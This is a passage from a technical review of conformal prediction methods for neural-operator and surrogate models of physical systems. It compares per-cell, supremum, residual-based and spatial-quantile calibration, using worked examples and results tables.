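Each curve's score is its largest pointwise error, so a curve with one large error can score as high as a curve with large errors everywhere. In the hand example, if run 9 had been off by 6 degrees instead of 3 at time 4, the constant band would be twice as wide at all four times. With the varying scale, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 3.0, and the half-width at time 1 would rise from 0.8 to 1.5 degrees, although none of the errors at time 1 had changed. The scale determines the band's relative width across the domain, but the worst scaled error still determines the threshold.

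With more calibration curves, the worst tenth of them no longer affect the threshold at α = 0.1. This protects against a few badly predicted curves, but it does not help when most curves have a large error somewhere, as when a model places a steep front slightly off its true position in almost every prediction.

Like other whole-function bands, this one covers single points more often than the target rate. In an example with 198 simulated curves and a 90% target, Diquigiovanni and colleagues found that the band scaled by the standard deviation covered each point about 98% of the time.

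Gray and colleagues describe how to use the supremum score for a neural operator. The trained model's output replaces the mean curve, and the scale is the standard deviation of the model's errors at each grid point. They call the method simple to apply but find that its sets are sometimes quite wide. Because the scale is the same for every input, the band cannot widen for inputs on which the model does badly, as it could if a second network predicted the scale from the input.

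## Calibrating point by point: surrogates for physics and weather, with and without reference solutions

When only pointwise coverage is needed, giving every grid point its own threshold avoids the width of a supremum band. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* applies this to surrogates for fluids, plasmas and the weather, some with more than 20 million output values. Gopakumar and colleagues call each output value, which is one variable at one place and time, a cell.

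### One threshold per cell

For n calibration simulations with M cells each, the surrogate's absolute errors form a table with one row per simulation and one column per cell. The method applies ordinary split conformal prediction to each column, so the thresholds form an array of the same shape as the output. The result is the joined band from the battery example, which has coverage of at least 1 − α at each cell but no coverage guarantee for the whole function.

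The researchers compare three scores, which ask different things of the surrogate:

- **Absolute error** needs only a trained surrogate.
- **Scaled error** divides the absolute error by a standard deviation that the surrogate supplies. Some of their networks estimate it by dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on repeated runs and measures how much the predictions vary.
- **Conformalised quantile regression** needs networks that predict a low and a high quantile of the output, here the 5th and 95th percentiles. The score is max(low − y, y − high). It measures how far the truth lies outside the two quantiles, and it is negative when the truth lies between them. The calibrated interval runs from low − q̂ to high + q̂, so a negative q̂ narrows it.

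The table gives results at α = 0.1. The "before" column gives the coverage of the surrogate's own uncertainty estimate without calibration. Widths are in normalised units, so they can be compared only within one problem. A U-Net is a network built from convolutions at several resolutions, and magnetohydrodynamics treats a plasma as an electrically conducting fluid.

| Problem and surrogate | Cells | Score | Coverage before | Coverage after | Average width | Calibration time |
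|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, small network | 32 | Absolute | – | 90.1% | 0.002 | 0.003 s |
| Wave equation, U-Net | 32,670 | Quantile | 97.0% | 89.2% | 0.132 | 8 s |
| Wave equation, U-Net | 32,670 | Absolute | – | 94.9% | 0.013 | 4 s |
| Wave equation, U-Net | 32,670 | Scaled | 4.5% | 90.3% | 0.012 | 40 s |
| Magnetohydrodynamics, FNO | 1,348,320 | Absolute | – | 90.2% | 0.039 | 359 s |
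| Tokamak camera, FNO | 2,867,200 | Absolute | – | 91.3% | 0.131 | 294 s |
| Global weather, graph network | 12,777,600 | Absolute | – | 90.0% | 1.34 | 366 s |
| Global weather, graph network | 12,777,600 | Scaled | 71.2% | 89.9% | 1.28 | 401 s |

Before calibration, the dropout intervals for the wave problem contained the truth at only 4.5% of cells. Calibration corrected this with a single multiplier per cell. The quantile networks covered too much. Calibration reduced their coverage to about 90%, but their intervals were still ten times as wide as those from the absolute error.

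Calibration takes little compute because it only sorts errors, and it ran on a standard laptop. The calibration times exclude the solver runs that produced the reference solutions: 100 for the wave problem, 500 for magnetohydrodynamics and 1,000 for Poisson's equation.

The coverages in the table are averages over both cells and test simulations. Averaging over thousands of cells does not remove chance variation, because every cell shares the same calibration and test simulations. For example, with the absolute error score on the wave problem and 100 calibration simulations, the expected coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%, if no scores tie, yet the table has 94.9%. The researchers attribute the excess to the guarantee being an inequality, but without ties the expected coverage cannot exceed 91%. Chance is a likelier explanation. If the errors at all cells rose and fell together, the measured coverage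 from 100 calibration and 100 test simulations would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

An average coverage near 90% can also hide cells with lower coverage. Under the Beta law for 100 calibration cases, about one cell in 18 has a true coverage below 85%, which is about 1,800 cells on the wave problem.

### New regimes and reused data

The researchers trained several surrogates in one physical regime, then calibrated and tested them in another. One Navier–Stokes surrogate was trained on flows with a viscosity of 0.001 and calibrated at 0.0001. Its dropout intervals covered 7.5% of its 40,960 cells before calibration and about 90% afterwards. The researchers present this as a guarantee for out-of-distribution predictions. However, only the network's training data came from a different regime. The calibration and test simulations came from the same one, so they were exchangeable,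 and the proof does not depend on how the network was trained. A user who moves to a third regime after calibrating has no guarantee.

Calibrated bands are wider when a model's training data poorly match its use. One test used a 409-million-parameter vision transformer pre-trained on several fluid equations but not on magnetohydrodynamics. Its band for plasma density had an average width of 0.062, compared with 0.015 for a smaller version fine-tuned on plasma data. Both bands had coverage within 0.25 percentage points of 90%.

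The researchers calibrated the fine-tuned model on the same simulations they had used to fine-tune it, arguing that the user cares only about performance in that regime. But the coverage theorem does not apply when a model is calibrated on its training data. Measured coverage of 89.8% suggests that fine-tuning on the calibration data did little harm here, though a network that memorised its training data could fall far short of the target coverage.

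Some of the data come from a real experiment. Fast cameras filmed the plasma in Britain's MAST tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma in a magnetic field. An FNO takes ten frames and predicts the next ten. The calibration pairs come from different moments of one plasma discharge. Coverage held for later discharges with similar plasma profiles but dropped for one with a dissimilar profile.

### Error bars for weather forecasts

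*Valid Error Bars for Neural Weather Models using Conformal Prediction* (Gopakumar, Oskarrson and colleagues, 2024) calibrates Hi-LAM, a graph neural network that forecasts the weather over the Nordic region. One forecast contains 17 variables on a 238 × 268 grid at 19 times up to 57 hours ahead, or 20.6 million cells. The calibration forecasts are from September 2021 and the test forecasts are from September 2022. Using the same month in both years limits the effect of the seasons.

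One version of the model outputs a single forecast, and another outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every cell. Before calibration, the 90% intervals from the standard deviations contained the truth 74.6% of the time. After calibration, coverage was 91.1% for both versions. The calibrated intervals had an average width of 1.13 standardised units for the single forecast, with the absolute error as the score, and 0.96 for the version with standard deviations.

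The source of the difference is clear for sunlight at ground level, which is zero at night and hard to predict under broken cloud by day. With the absolute error, every forecast has the same threshold at 33 hours ahead, whether that falls at noon or midnight, so the interval is wide at midnight too. The version with standard deviations gives a very narrow interval at night. Both versions satisfy the guarantee, because marginal coverage allows a method to cover too much at night and too little by day.

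Separate thresholds also let the band widen as errors grow with lead time. In the ten-day global forecasts, the error bars on the last day are wide enough to show that the model no longer predicts most of the weather pattern.

Exchangeability is harder to defend for weather than for simulations. The global study calibrated on forecasts started twice a day through 2018 and tested on 2019. It argues that forecasts started on different days are exchangeable because each is a separate problem determined by its starting state. That is how the network treats them, but its errors also depend on the actual weather, and two ten-day forecasts started 12 hours apart cover the same weather for nine and a half days. The calibration year therefore contains about 710 forecasts but far fewer independent cases, and coverage for the following year is less certain than the Beta law with n = 710 implies. The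 study removed the last ten days of 2018 to limit this overlap with the test set. Average coverage in 2019 was within 0.2 points of the target, so the change of year had little effect overall, but an average over a year and the whole globe cannot rule out weeks or regions with poor coverage.

### One threshold for all locations

Thresholds for individual cells exist only on the calibration grid. A DeepONet predicts the output at any location, so it suits a single threshold that applies everywhere. *Conformalized-DeepONet* (Moya, Mollaali and colleagues, 2024) calibrates on triplets of an input function, a location and the true value there. The score is the scaled error, or the quantile score for a DeepONet that predicts quantiles.

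One of their test problems is a pendulum pushed by a random force for one second. They calibrated on 500 triplets at α = 0.05 and measured coverage at 100 time points on each of 100 new curves. A DeepONet trained to estimate its own standard deviation covered 3.8% of points before calibration and 94.7% after. The quantile version's coverage rose from 55.3% to 95.9%.

They also reshuffled the data 200 times for several calibration sizes. With 500 triplets, the most common coverage was above 95%, which they attributed to the small sample. The Beta law predicts a slight excess like this, since for n = 500 and α = 0.05 the average coverage is 95.0% and the most likely coverage is 95.2%.

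In these experiments each triplet comes from its own input function, so the n + 1 triplets are exchangeable and the guarantee holds for a new pair of function and location drawn in the same way. As with any pooled threshold, the guarantee is an average over locations. Suppose half the locations have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1 and the other half with standard deviation 2. A single threshold on the absolute error that covers 90% overall is about 2.6, and it covers 99% at the easy locations and 81% at the hard ones. Separate thresholds of 1.64 and 3.29 cover 90% at both, and their average is slightly lower than the single threshold.

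Later papers describe these methods inconsistently. Stent and Boullé say that both Gopakumar's and Moya's methods pool the scores from all calibration samples and grid locations to calibrate a single quantile. This is correct for Moya and colleagues, but Gopakumar and colleagues define a threshold with a separate entry for every time, place and variable. Stiller and colleagues describe both methods as treating whole trajectories as the exchangeable units, which fits Gopakumar's cell-by-cell calibration but not Moya's triplets. Stent and Boullé's main objection still holds, because neither method controls how much of any one solution lies inside the band.

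### Counting functions instead of grid points

Pooling becomes riskier when each calibration function contributes many points. Suppose there are five functions with 1,000 points each, and each function's error is the same at all its points. At α = 0.1, an analyst who treats the 5,000 scores as separate cases uses the 4,501st smallest as the threshold, which is the largest of the five functions' errors. A new function exceeds it with probability 1/6, so coverage is 83% instead of the intended 90%. With 15 functions, the same rule gives 87.5%.

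A valid correction has to count functions, since only they are exchangeable. Let Lᵢ(q) be the fraction of function i's points whose score exceeds q. Choose the smallest q̂ for which

L₁(q̂) + … + Lₙ(q̂) + 1 ≤ α(n + 1).

The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the new function misses everywhere. Suppose the new function's scores were known too, and let q* be the smallest threshold at which the n + 1 fractions add up to at most α(n + 1). Because q* depends on all n + 1 functions in the same way, the new function's expected fraction at q* is 1/(n + 1) of the expected total, and so at most α. The fraction Lₙ₊₁ never exceeds 1, so q̂ also keeps the total within α(n + 1) and must be at least q*. Raising the threshold never adds misses, so the new function's expected fraction of missed points at q̂ is also at most α. Statisticians call this argument conformal risk control.

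q̂ is the (1 − α)(n + 1)/n quantile of the pooled scores. With n = 500 functions and α = 0.1, this level is 90.2% instead of 90%, which hardly changes the band. With 15 functions it is 96%, and with five it exceeds 100%, so no finite threshold is enough. The level does not depend on the number of grid points M, and a finer grid does little to make coverage less variable when errors within a function are strongly correlated.

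Individual points can be valid calibration units when the solution is fixed and only the location is random. A physics-informed neural network learns a solution of a differential equation by minimising its violation of that equation at sampled points. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) calibrates such a network on held-out labelled points of the solution. If these points and the new point are drawn independently from the same distribution over the domain, they are exchangeable. The coverage guarantee is then an average over that solution's domain and does not carry over to the solution for a different input.

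### Scoring a prediction by its equation residual

All these methods need reference solutions, which come from the slow solver runs that the surrogate is meant to replace. In *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), Gopakumar, Gray and others calibrate on how much the surrogate's predictions violate the differential equation. They can calculate this without a solver. The procedure has four steps.

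1. Move every term of the equation to one side, so that it reads D(u) = 0. For the heat equation, D(u) = ∂u/∂t − ∂²u/∂x².
2. Run the surrogate on n calibration inputs.
3. Replace each derivative by differences between neighbouring grid values. The second derivative becomes (u(x + h) − 2u(x) + u(x − h))/h², where h is the grid spacing. A convolution with the fixed weights 1, −2 and 1 calculates this at all cells in one pass.
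4. Use the absolute value of D at each cell, the physics residual error, as the score.

Suppose a surrogate for the heat equation predicts temperatures of 2.00, 2.10 and 2.00 at three neighbouring points 0.1 apart, and 1.92 at the middle point 0.01 time units later. The time derivative is about −0.18/0.01 = −18, and the second space derivative is −0.20/0.01 = −20. The residual is their difference, 2, which can be computed without knowing the true temperatures and shows that the predicted temperature falls too slowly at the middle point.

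The marginal version calibrates each cell separately. With probability at least 1 − α, the new prediction's residual at a given cell lies between −q̂ and q̂. The joint version divides each residual by its typical size at that cell and takes the largest value over the domain, as the supremum score does for errors. The whole residual field then stays within its limits with probability at least 1 − α. The typical sizes should come from a separate batch of inputs, which requires only a few more surrogate runs.

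The researchers test the method on surrogates for the wave equation, the Navier–Stokes equations and magnetohydrodynamics. They calculate the residual with a coarse approximation of D that takes little compute. This is valid because they use the same approximation for calibration and new cases, but it gives even an exact solution a non-zero residual. For a sine wave with eight grid points per wavelength, the three-point formula understates the second derivative by 5%. Part of the threshold therefore comes from the grid rather than the surrogate.

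### What a bound on the residual is worth

The residual score does not involve the candidate answer y, so step 5 of the split procedure, taken literally, would keep every possible function when the residual is at most q̂ and none otherwise. The coverage guarantee is correct, but it concerns the residual, as the researchers state when they place their error bars in "residual space".

Once the surrogate has run, the user can calculate the residual of its prediction directly, so a probability statement about the residual adds little. The user usually wants to know the error in the solution, and how strongly the residual is linked to that error depends on the equation. For Poisson's equation in one dimension, −u″ = f on [0, 1] with exact boundary values, the link is strong, since the error is at most one eighth of the largest residual.

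Some equations amplify a small residual into a large error. Suppose a surrogate starts from the correct value and has a constant residual of 0.01. For du/dt = −5u, its error never exceeds 0.002. For du/dt = 5u, its error reaches 0.29 after one time unit and 44 after two. Chaotic flows also amplify small disturbances, so a small residual guarantees a small error only over a short time.

A prediction can have zero residual and still be useless. A field that is zero everywhere satisfies the unforced heat, wave and Navier–Stokes equations exactly, whatever the input, but it violates any nonzero initial condition. A residual check therefore has to include the initial and boundary conditions.

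The calibrated threshold is most useful for deciding which predictions to reject. The researchers propose accepting a prediction only when its residual stays within the limits, and they apply the method to models of tokamak plasmas. Rejected cases can go to the numerical solver. If the limits come from the joint version, the rule rejects at most a fraction α of exchangeable inputs, so the user can estimate in advance how many solver runs to expect. Calibrating in a new regime requires only new inputs, whereas the cell-by-cell method would need perhaps 500 more simulations.

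The alarm checks only whether a prediction violates the equation more than is normal for the surrogate. If the surrogate violates the equation badly on every input, q̂ is large and about 90% of its predictions still pass at α = 0.1. Judging whether an accepted prediction is good enough requires a tolerance from outside the calibration, such as the largest imbalance of forces that an engineer can accept.

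If reference solutions are available, the residual can also set the width of a band around the prediction. *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the score |y − f̂(x)| / (1 + λ|R(x)|), where R(x) is the residual of the prediction and λ is a constant. The interval is f̂(x) ± q̂(1 + λ|R(x)|). With q̂ = 0.02 and λ = 1, the half-width is 0.02 where the residual is zero and 0.10 where it is 4. The coverage guarantee now applies to the true solution and needs no stability assumption, as long as the user fixes λ before calibration.

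The band is efficient only if residuals are large where errors are large, which is not the case for some equations. Suppose a surrogate for the one-dimensional Poisson equation has a residual of 8 between x = 0.2 and x = 0.3 and zero elsewhere. Its error peaks at about 0.14 inside that strip but is still 0.08 at x = 0.6, where the residual is zero. The residual would make the band narrowest there, so q̂ would have to grow to compensate.

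## Covering most of the domain: Darcy flow with a learned error estimate

An equation residual locates violations of the equation, which are often not where the prediction is wrong. A second network can learn the size of the error directly, from cases where the true solution is available, so the band can widen on hard inputs as well as in hard places. Ma, Pitt and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification for Operator Learning via Conformal Prediction*, built a method of this kind called UQNO, short for uncertainty-quantified neural operator. It aims at partial coverage, so the band may miss the true field on a share γ of the domain. (The paper itself writes α for γ and δ for α.)

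### Two networks and one factor

Let a be the input function, such as a permeability map, u(a) the true pressure field and Ĝ(a) the neural operator's prediction of it. A second neural operator E takes the same input and returns a positive number at every location x, its estimate of the prediction error there. The prediction set at x consists of all values y with

‖y − Ĝ(a)(x)‖ ≤ λ E(a)(x).

For a pressure, the prediction set at x is the interval Ĝ(a)(x) ± λE(a)(x), and for a velocity it is a disc or a ball. E determines where the band is wide, and calibration chooses only the single factor λ, which sets the overall width.

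The predictor and the error estimator need different training data. The predictor's errors are smaller on its own training functions than on new ones and may lie in different places, so an estimator trained on those errors would learn the wrong error pattern. Ma and colleagues therefore train the predictor on half of their 5,000 Darcy training functions and the error estimator on the other half. They calibrate on a third set that neither network has seen.

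### The quantile loss

The estimate at each location should be a value that the error seldom exceeds. Ma and colleagues train E with the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. If the actual error at a location is e and the estimate is E, the loss there is

- (1 − γ)(e − E) when the error is larger than the estimate, and
- γ(E − e) when it is not,

averaged over locations and training functions. With γ = 0.1, an estimate that is one unit too low costs 0.9, and one that is a unit too high costs 0.1. Raising E slightly saves 1 − γ times the probability that the error is above it, and adds γ times the probability that it is below. The two balance when the error is below E with probability 1 − γ, so the loss pushes the network towards the 90th percentile of the error at each location.

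The journal text gives errors outside the estimate the weight 1 − γ, as above, but the displayed equation mistakenly gives them γ. The preprint of the same title by Ma, Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2024) contains the same mismatch, so the revision did not correct it. The group's software uses the weighting in the text. NeuralOperator's *Source code for neuralop.losses.data_losses*, from the open-source library that includes UQNO, gives underestimated errors the weight 0.9 when the parameter `alpha` is 0.1. The documentation in that file wrongly describes `alpha` as the share of points expected to fall within the predicted limits, while the code treats it as the share outside. A user who follows the description and enters 0.9 trains the network towards the 10th percentile.

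Such a mistake does not harm coverage, because calibration corrects the scale. If the errors at a location are normally distributed, the 10th percentile of their absolute size is 0.13 standard deviations and the 90th is 1.64. If the errors had this shape everywhere, λ would be about 13 times larger and the band would be unchanged. The band is worse where the predictor is almost exact on most inputs and badly wrong on a few, as might happen where a steep front only sometimes reaches. The 10th percentile there is close to zero, although the large errors are the ones that matter.

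The code also divides the loss at each location by the largest error there in the current training batch, so locations with small errors count about as much in training as those with large ones.

### A score that ignores the worst places

Calibration works with the ratio of the actual to the estimated error,

ρ(a, x) = ‖u(a)(x) − Ĝ(a)(x)‖ / E(a)(x).

The band with factor λ contains the truth at x exactly when ρ(a, x) ≤ λ. A calibration function on M grid points has M such ratios. Using the largest as the score would give the supremum score and whole-function coverage. Partial coverage allows a share γ of the points to lie outside the band, so the score can be a smaller ratio.

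In the earlier example of nine battery runs, with the same scale of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees, setting γ = 0.25 lets the band miss at one of the four times. The score of a run is then its third-smallest scaled error. Run 9 had one large error, at time 4, and its score falls from 1.5 to 0.6. Run 8 had scaled errors of 1.6 at two of the times, so its score stays at 1.6. At α = 0.1 the threshold is the largest score, which is still 1.6. At α = 0.2 it is the second-largest, which falls from 1.5 to 1.2, making the band a fifth narrower.

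### The Hoeffding correction

Ma and colleagues want a guarantee for the continuous domain, and they treat the M grid points as a sample from it. A band that contains the truth at 90% of the sampled points may contain it on only 88% of the domain. UQNO therefore adds a safety margin t. Its score is the ratio that a share 1 − γ + t of the grid points does not exceed, which is 90% plus t when γ = 0.1.

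Hoeffding's inequality determines how large the margin must be. If the M points are independent random draws from the domain, the covered share of the points exceeds the covered share of the domain by t or more with probability at most e^(−2Mt²). The band can then fail on a new function in two ways:

1. It covers less than 1 − γ + t of the points. Calibrating the score at a failure probability of α − e^(−2Mt²) limits the chance of this to that amount.
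2. It covers at least 1 − γ + t of the points but less than 1 − γ of the domain. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most e^(−2Mt²).

The two terms add up to α. The first must be positive, so t must exceed √(ln(1/α)/(2M)). At exactly that value, Hoeffding's term equals α and the threshold is infinite.

For α = 0.1 on an N × N grid, the minimum t is 1.073/N. On a 12 × 12 grid, t must exceed 0.089, so the band has to contain nearly 99% of the 144 points instead of the 90% the user asked for. On an 84 × 84 grid, the minimum is 0.013, and the band has to contain 91.3% of the points.

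The correction raises both the share of points the band must cover and the probability with which it must cover them. Suppose a user wants to cover 90% of the domain on 90% of inputs and gives half of α to each kind of failure. On the 84 × 84 grid, t is then 0.0146, and the band must cover 91.5% of the points with probability 95%. With 500 calibration functions, the threshold is the 476th smallest score instead of the 451st. On the 12 × 12 grid, the user cannot divide α evenly, because t would be 0.102 and the band would have to cover more than 100% of the points. The largest margin available there is 0.1, which uses 0.056 of the failure probability. The user therefore gets a band that contains the truth at all 144 points with probability 95.6%.

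A stricter tolerance needs a finer grid. The margin t cannot exceed γ, so M must be larger than ln(1/α)/(2γ²), which is 115 points for α = γ = 0.1 and about 23,000 for α = γ = 0.01.

An implementation should use the ⌈M(1 − γ + t)⌉-th smallest ratio as the score and the usual conformal rank with α reduced to α − e^(−2Mt²). The printed formulas leave out the factor M and round the conformal rank two places too low. With 500 calibration functions, the rank error lowers coverage by about 0.4 percentage points.

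### Why the points have to be random

Hoeffding's inequality assumes randomly sampled points, so it gives no guarantee on a regular grid. If the band misses the truth on a tenth of the domain, the chance that 144 random points all avoid that region is 0.9 to the power 144, about 3 in 10 million. A regular 12 × 12 grid can avoid it with certainty, because the gaps between grid points take up almost the entire domain. The predictor may well be worse in those gaps, since it learned only from values on the grid. Stent and Boullé object to UQNO on these grounds. Standard Fourier neural operators run on fixed grids, so the correction widens the band, but the proof meant to justify it doesn't apply.

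Each function needs its own random sample of points. The factor λ depends on the calibration functions' ratios, and therefore on their points. If the new function used the same points, its M hits and misses would no longer be independent once λ is known, and the inequality requires that independence.

In their second test problem, Ma and colleagues predict the air pressure on the surface of a car at the 3,586 fixed nodes of each car's mesh. If a mesh is finer in some areas than in others, 90% of its nodes may not cover 90% of the surface.

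The correction also limited which guarantees they could choose. They set the failure probability to 0.02 on both problems, which makes the minimum t 0.003 on the 421 × 421 Darcy grid and 0.023 on the car mesh. They therefore could not use a tolerance of γ = 0.02 on the car mesh, and used 0.04 and 0.12 instead.

| Problem | γ | Share of points required, at least | Average half-width | Test functions that met the requirement |
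|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | 0.02 | 98.3% | 0.00062 | 98.6% |
| Darcy flow | 0.10 | 90.3% | 0.00045 | 99.8% |
| Car pressure | 0.04 | 98.3% | 0.551 | 98.2% |
| Car pressure | 0.12 | 90.3% | 0.400 | 100% |

All four results meet the 98% target, and the two with the looser tolerance exceed it by a wide margin. UQNO's bands on the Darcy problem were also narrower than those from dropout or a Laplace approximation. Ma and colleagues do not report a comparison with the constant-width band, which needs no second network.

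### The spatial quantile as the score

Stent and Boullé drop the correction. They keep UQNO's two networks and its factor λ, but aim for a guarantee only about the grid points, so the score can be the plain spatial (1 − γ)-quantile of the ratios. Their algorithm is as follows.

1. Split the labelled functions at random into three sets, typically about 60% for the predictor, 30% for the error estimator and 10% for calibration.
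2. Train the predictor Ĝ on the first set and freeze it.
3. Train the estimator E on the errors that Ĝ makes on the second set, and freeze it too.
4. For each calibration function, compute the M ratios and take the ⌈(1 − γ)M⌉-th smallest as its score. On a 12 × 12 grid with γ = 0.1, this is the 130th of 144.
5. Let λ̂ be the usual k-th smallest of the n scores.
6. For a new input a, report the band Ĝ(a)(x) ± λ̂E(a)(x).

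Their theorem states that if the n calibration inputs and the new one are exchangeable, then

P(the band contains the truth on at least a share 1 − γ of the grid points) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof combines the usual rank argument with the fact that a function's score is at most λ exactly when at least ⌈(1 − γ)M⌉ of its ratios are at most λ, that is, when the band with factor λ contains the truth on the required share of points. The event in the theorem is therefore that the new score is at most λ̂. The score and the guarantee are defined on the same points, so there is no sampling error to correct.

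If no scores are tied, the coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), as in any split conformal method. UQNO's guarantee is only a lower bound, so its users cannot tell in advance how far coverage will exceed the target.

If E equalled the true error everywhere, every ratio would be 1, λ̂ would be 1, and the edge of the band would pass exactly through the truth. If E were zero at a point where the error is not, the ratio there would be infinite. With a supremum score, the whole band would become infinite if more than a share α of the calibration functions had even one such point. The spatial quantile would stay finite as long as such points covered no more than a tenth of the grid. Stent and Boullé rule out exact zeros by ending the estimator with a softplus, a smooth function whose output is always positive.

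The ratios can have different weights. The general theorem holds for any probability measure on the points and any non-negative measure of error that satisfies a mild technical condition. On the car mesh, for example, a user could weight each node by the area around it, so that "90% of the surface" would mean 90% of its area, up to the accuracy of the mesh. The theorem also has a version for the continuous domain, but a computer can't calculate its score exactly from finitely many values.

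### The same networks under both rules

To isolate the effect of the correction, Stent and Boullé calibrated the same trained networks with both rules on the same calibration functions, with α = γ = 0.1. Both networks are four-layer Fourier neural operators.

For Darcy flow, they trained the predictor on 2,000 functions and the estimator on 1,000, with 500 more for calibration and 1,000 for testing. For the Navier–Stokes equations, at a viscosity of 0.0001, the task is to predict the vorticity at time 21 from the vorticity at time 11. This task is harder, and the predictor has a relative error of about 13% even with 5,000 training functions. The estimator had 3,000. They trained a new pair of networks for each grid on a laptop, which took from five minutes at the coarsest resolution to 90 minutes at the finest.

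The table gives the factor λ̂ under each rule, with the smallest margin t that UQNO's proof allows on that grid. Both rules multiply the same estimate E, so the ratio of the two factors is also the ratio of the band widths.

| Problem | Grid | Smallest t | λ̂, spatial quantile | λ̂, UQNO | UQNO's band is wider by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy | 12 × 12 | 0.089 | 1.84 | 4.38 | 2.37 |
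| Darcy | 20 × 20 | 0.054 | 1.59 | 2.24 | 1.41 |
| Darcy | 30 × 30 | 0.036 | 1.48 | 1.92 | 1.29 |
| Darcy | 42 × 42 | 0.026 | 1.64 | 2.05 | 1.25 |
| Darcy | 60 × 60 | 0.018 | 1.42 | 1.66 | 1.17 |
| Darcy | 84 × 84 | 0.013 | 1.54 | 1.79 | 1.16 |
| Navier–Stokes | 16 × 16 | 0.067 | 1.92 | 3.42 | 1.78 |
| Navier–Stokes | 32 × 32 | 0.034 | 1.76 | 2.34 | 1.33 |
| Navier–Stokes | 64 × 64 | 0.017 | 1.72 | 2.11 | 1.23 |

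The extra width from the correction shrinks quickly as the grid becomes finer, then levels off. Going from 42 to 84 points per side halves t, but UQNO's band is still 16% wider. Part of this remaining width arises because UQNO has to calibrate at a lower failure probability.

The narrower bands remained valid. Stent and Boullé reshuffled the calibration and test functions 3,000 times, and coverage under the spatial quantile was centred near the 90% target at every resolution, for both Darcy flow and Navier–Stokes. UQNO's coverage was near 98% on the 60 × 60 Darcy grid. On the 12 × 12 grid, its band covered practically the whole grid, so nearly every test function met the requirement.

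These tests check the band on the same grid used for calibration. UQNO's correction is meant to protect against failures between grid points, and these tests cannot show whether it does.

The factors in the fourth column are all well above 1, although E is meant to estimate the 90th percentile of the error. Even a perfect estimate at every location would cover 90% of the points only on average over functions, and many functions would fall short of 90%. The factor has to be large enough that at least 90% of the points are covered for nine functions in ten. An imperfect estimator raises the factor further.

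### What a learned estimate costs in data

Training the second network leaves fewer functions for training the first. With thousands of functions this matters little, but with a few hundred it can make the method worse than using no error estimate. Wang and colleagues tested this on the Navier–Stokes equations at the lower viscosity of 0.00001. Every method had 800 trajectories for training, 200 for calibration and 200 for testing. The UQNO-style method used 400 of the training trajectories for the predictor and 400 for an estimator of the 99th percentile of the error. The constant-width band used a predictor trained on all 800. They scored each function by its largest ratio, so the bands have whole-grid coverage without a correction.

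| Target coverage | Coverage, constant width | Half-width, constant | Coverage, learned estimate | Average half-width, learned estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.1% | 3.91 | 90.2% | 8.03 |
| 94% | 94.0% | 4.08 | 94.1% | 12.6 |
| 98% | 98.0% | 4.35 | 98.1% | 27.2 |

Coverage is on target in every row. The learned estimate makes the band twice as wide at 90% and more than six times as wide at 98%.

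Some of the loss comes from halving each network's training data, but the way the widths grow as the target rises suggests another cause. Under a maximum score, a single location where the error estimate is far too small determines the ratio for the entire function, and a few such functions determine λ̂ at high coverage.

Wang and colleagues demonstrate this weakness with a different error estimate, which needs no separate training set. They train a second predictor on the same 800 trajectories after adding noise to the outputs, with a standard deviation 5% of the data's. They assume that where the two predictors disagree, the prediction is fragile and the error probably large. The disagreement is close to zero at scattered points where the two predictions happen to cross, so they average it over windows of 15 × 15 grid points and add the small floor that keeps the denominator away from zero.

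At a target of 96%, the band from the smoothed disagreement has an average half-width of 3.79, compared with 4.19 for the constant band. Without the smoothing the half-width is 83.6, and without the smoothing or the floor it is about 200,000, still with valid coverage. They use both steps in their own method, but their description of the UQNO-style baseline includes neither. Some of that baseline's width may therefore come from small error estimates that the same steps would have corrected.

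The paper's small standard errors also understate the uncertainty in the gain over the constant band, because they reflect only the reshuffling of calibration and test data. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues retrained the noisy predictor five times, with noise from 1% to 20%. With the default amount of noise, the half-width at 96% was 3.41, compared with 3.79 in the first experiment. Retraining alone can thus shift the result by about as much as the 10% advantage over the constant band, although all five retrained versions still beat that band.

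A spatial quantile should suit learned error estimates better than a maximum, because it ignores the tenth of the locations where the estimate is worst. Stent and Boullé do not test this. They compare their bands only with UQNO's, which use the same estimate, so their results also do not show how much the second network improves on a constant width. A user can easily check this by setting aside a few training functions, calibrating learned and constant-width bands on them, and choosing the narrower kind before using the real calibration set.

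### The uncovered tenth

With γ = 0.1 on an 84 × 84 grid, the true field may lie outside the band at 705 of the 7,056 points. The theorem allows these points to form a solid block of 26 × 27, for example around a heat source. When the output is a sequence of ten snapshots, as in Wang and colleagues' problem, the band can miss the entire last snapshot and still count as a success.

The points outside the band are likely to cluster, because errors do. Wang and colleagues' band is widest around the cores of vortices and along shear layers, where neighbouring streams move at different speeds. If the error estimate is too low in such a place, it is probably too low at many neighbouring points. In one of Ma and colleagues' car examples, a band based on dropout contained the true pressure at 93% of the mesh points, enough to meet a 90% requirement, but missed the region of high error on the upper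 part of the car's front.

The score also does not measure how far outside the band the truth lies. Multiplying the errors at a function's worst 5% of points by a thousand leaves its score unchanged. Large enough errors at those points would ruin even an estimate of total flow, which can otherwise tolerate a few misses. If the goal is to find the highest pressure on a surface, the ignored points are likely to include it. Ma and colleagues leave worst-case notions of risk to future work.

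A smaller γ reduces the gap but widens the band. On the Darcy problem, UQNO's average half-width rose by 38% when Ma and colleagues lowered the tolerance from 10% to 2% of the domain. Once γ is below 1/M, the score is the largest ratio and the band covers the whole grid.

If the critical places are known in advance, the user can protect them without making the band's requirements stricter everywhere, for example by giving those places more weight in the general form of Stent and Boullé's theorem. When the band succeeds, a region that carries more than a share γ of the weight cannot lie entirely outside it. Protecting a single point this way requires giving it more than γ of the weight, so at γ = 0.1 at most nine points can be protected individually.

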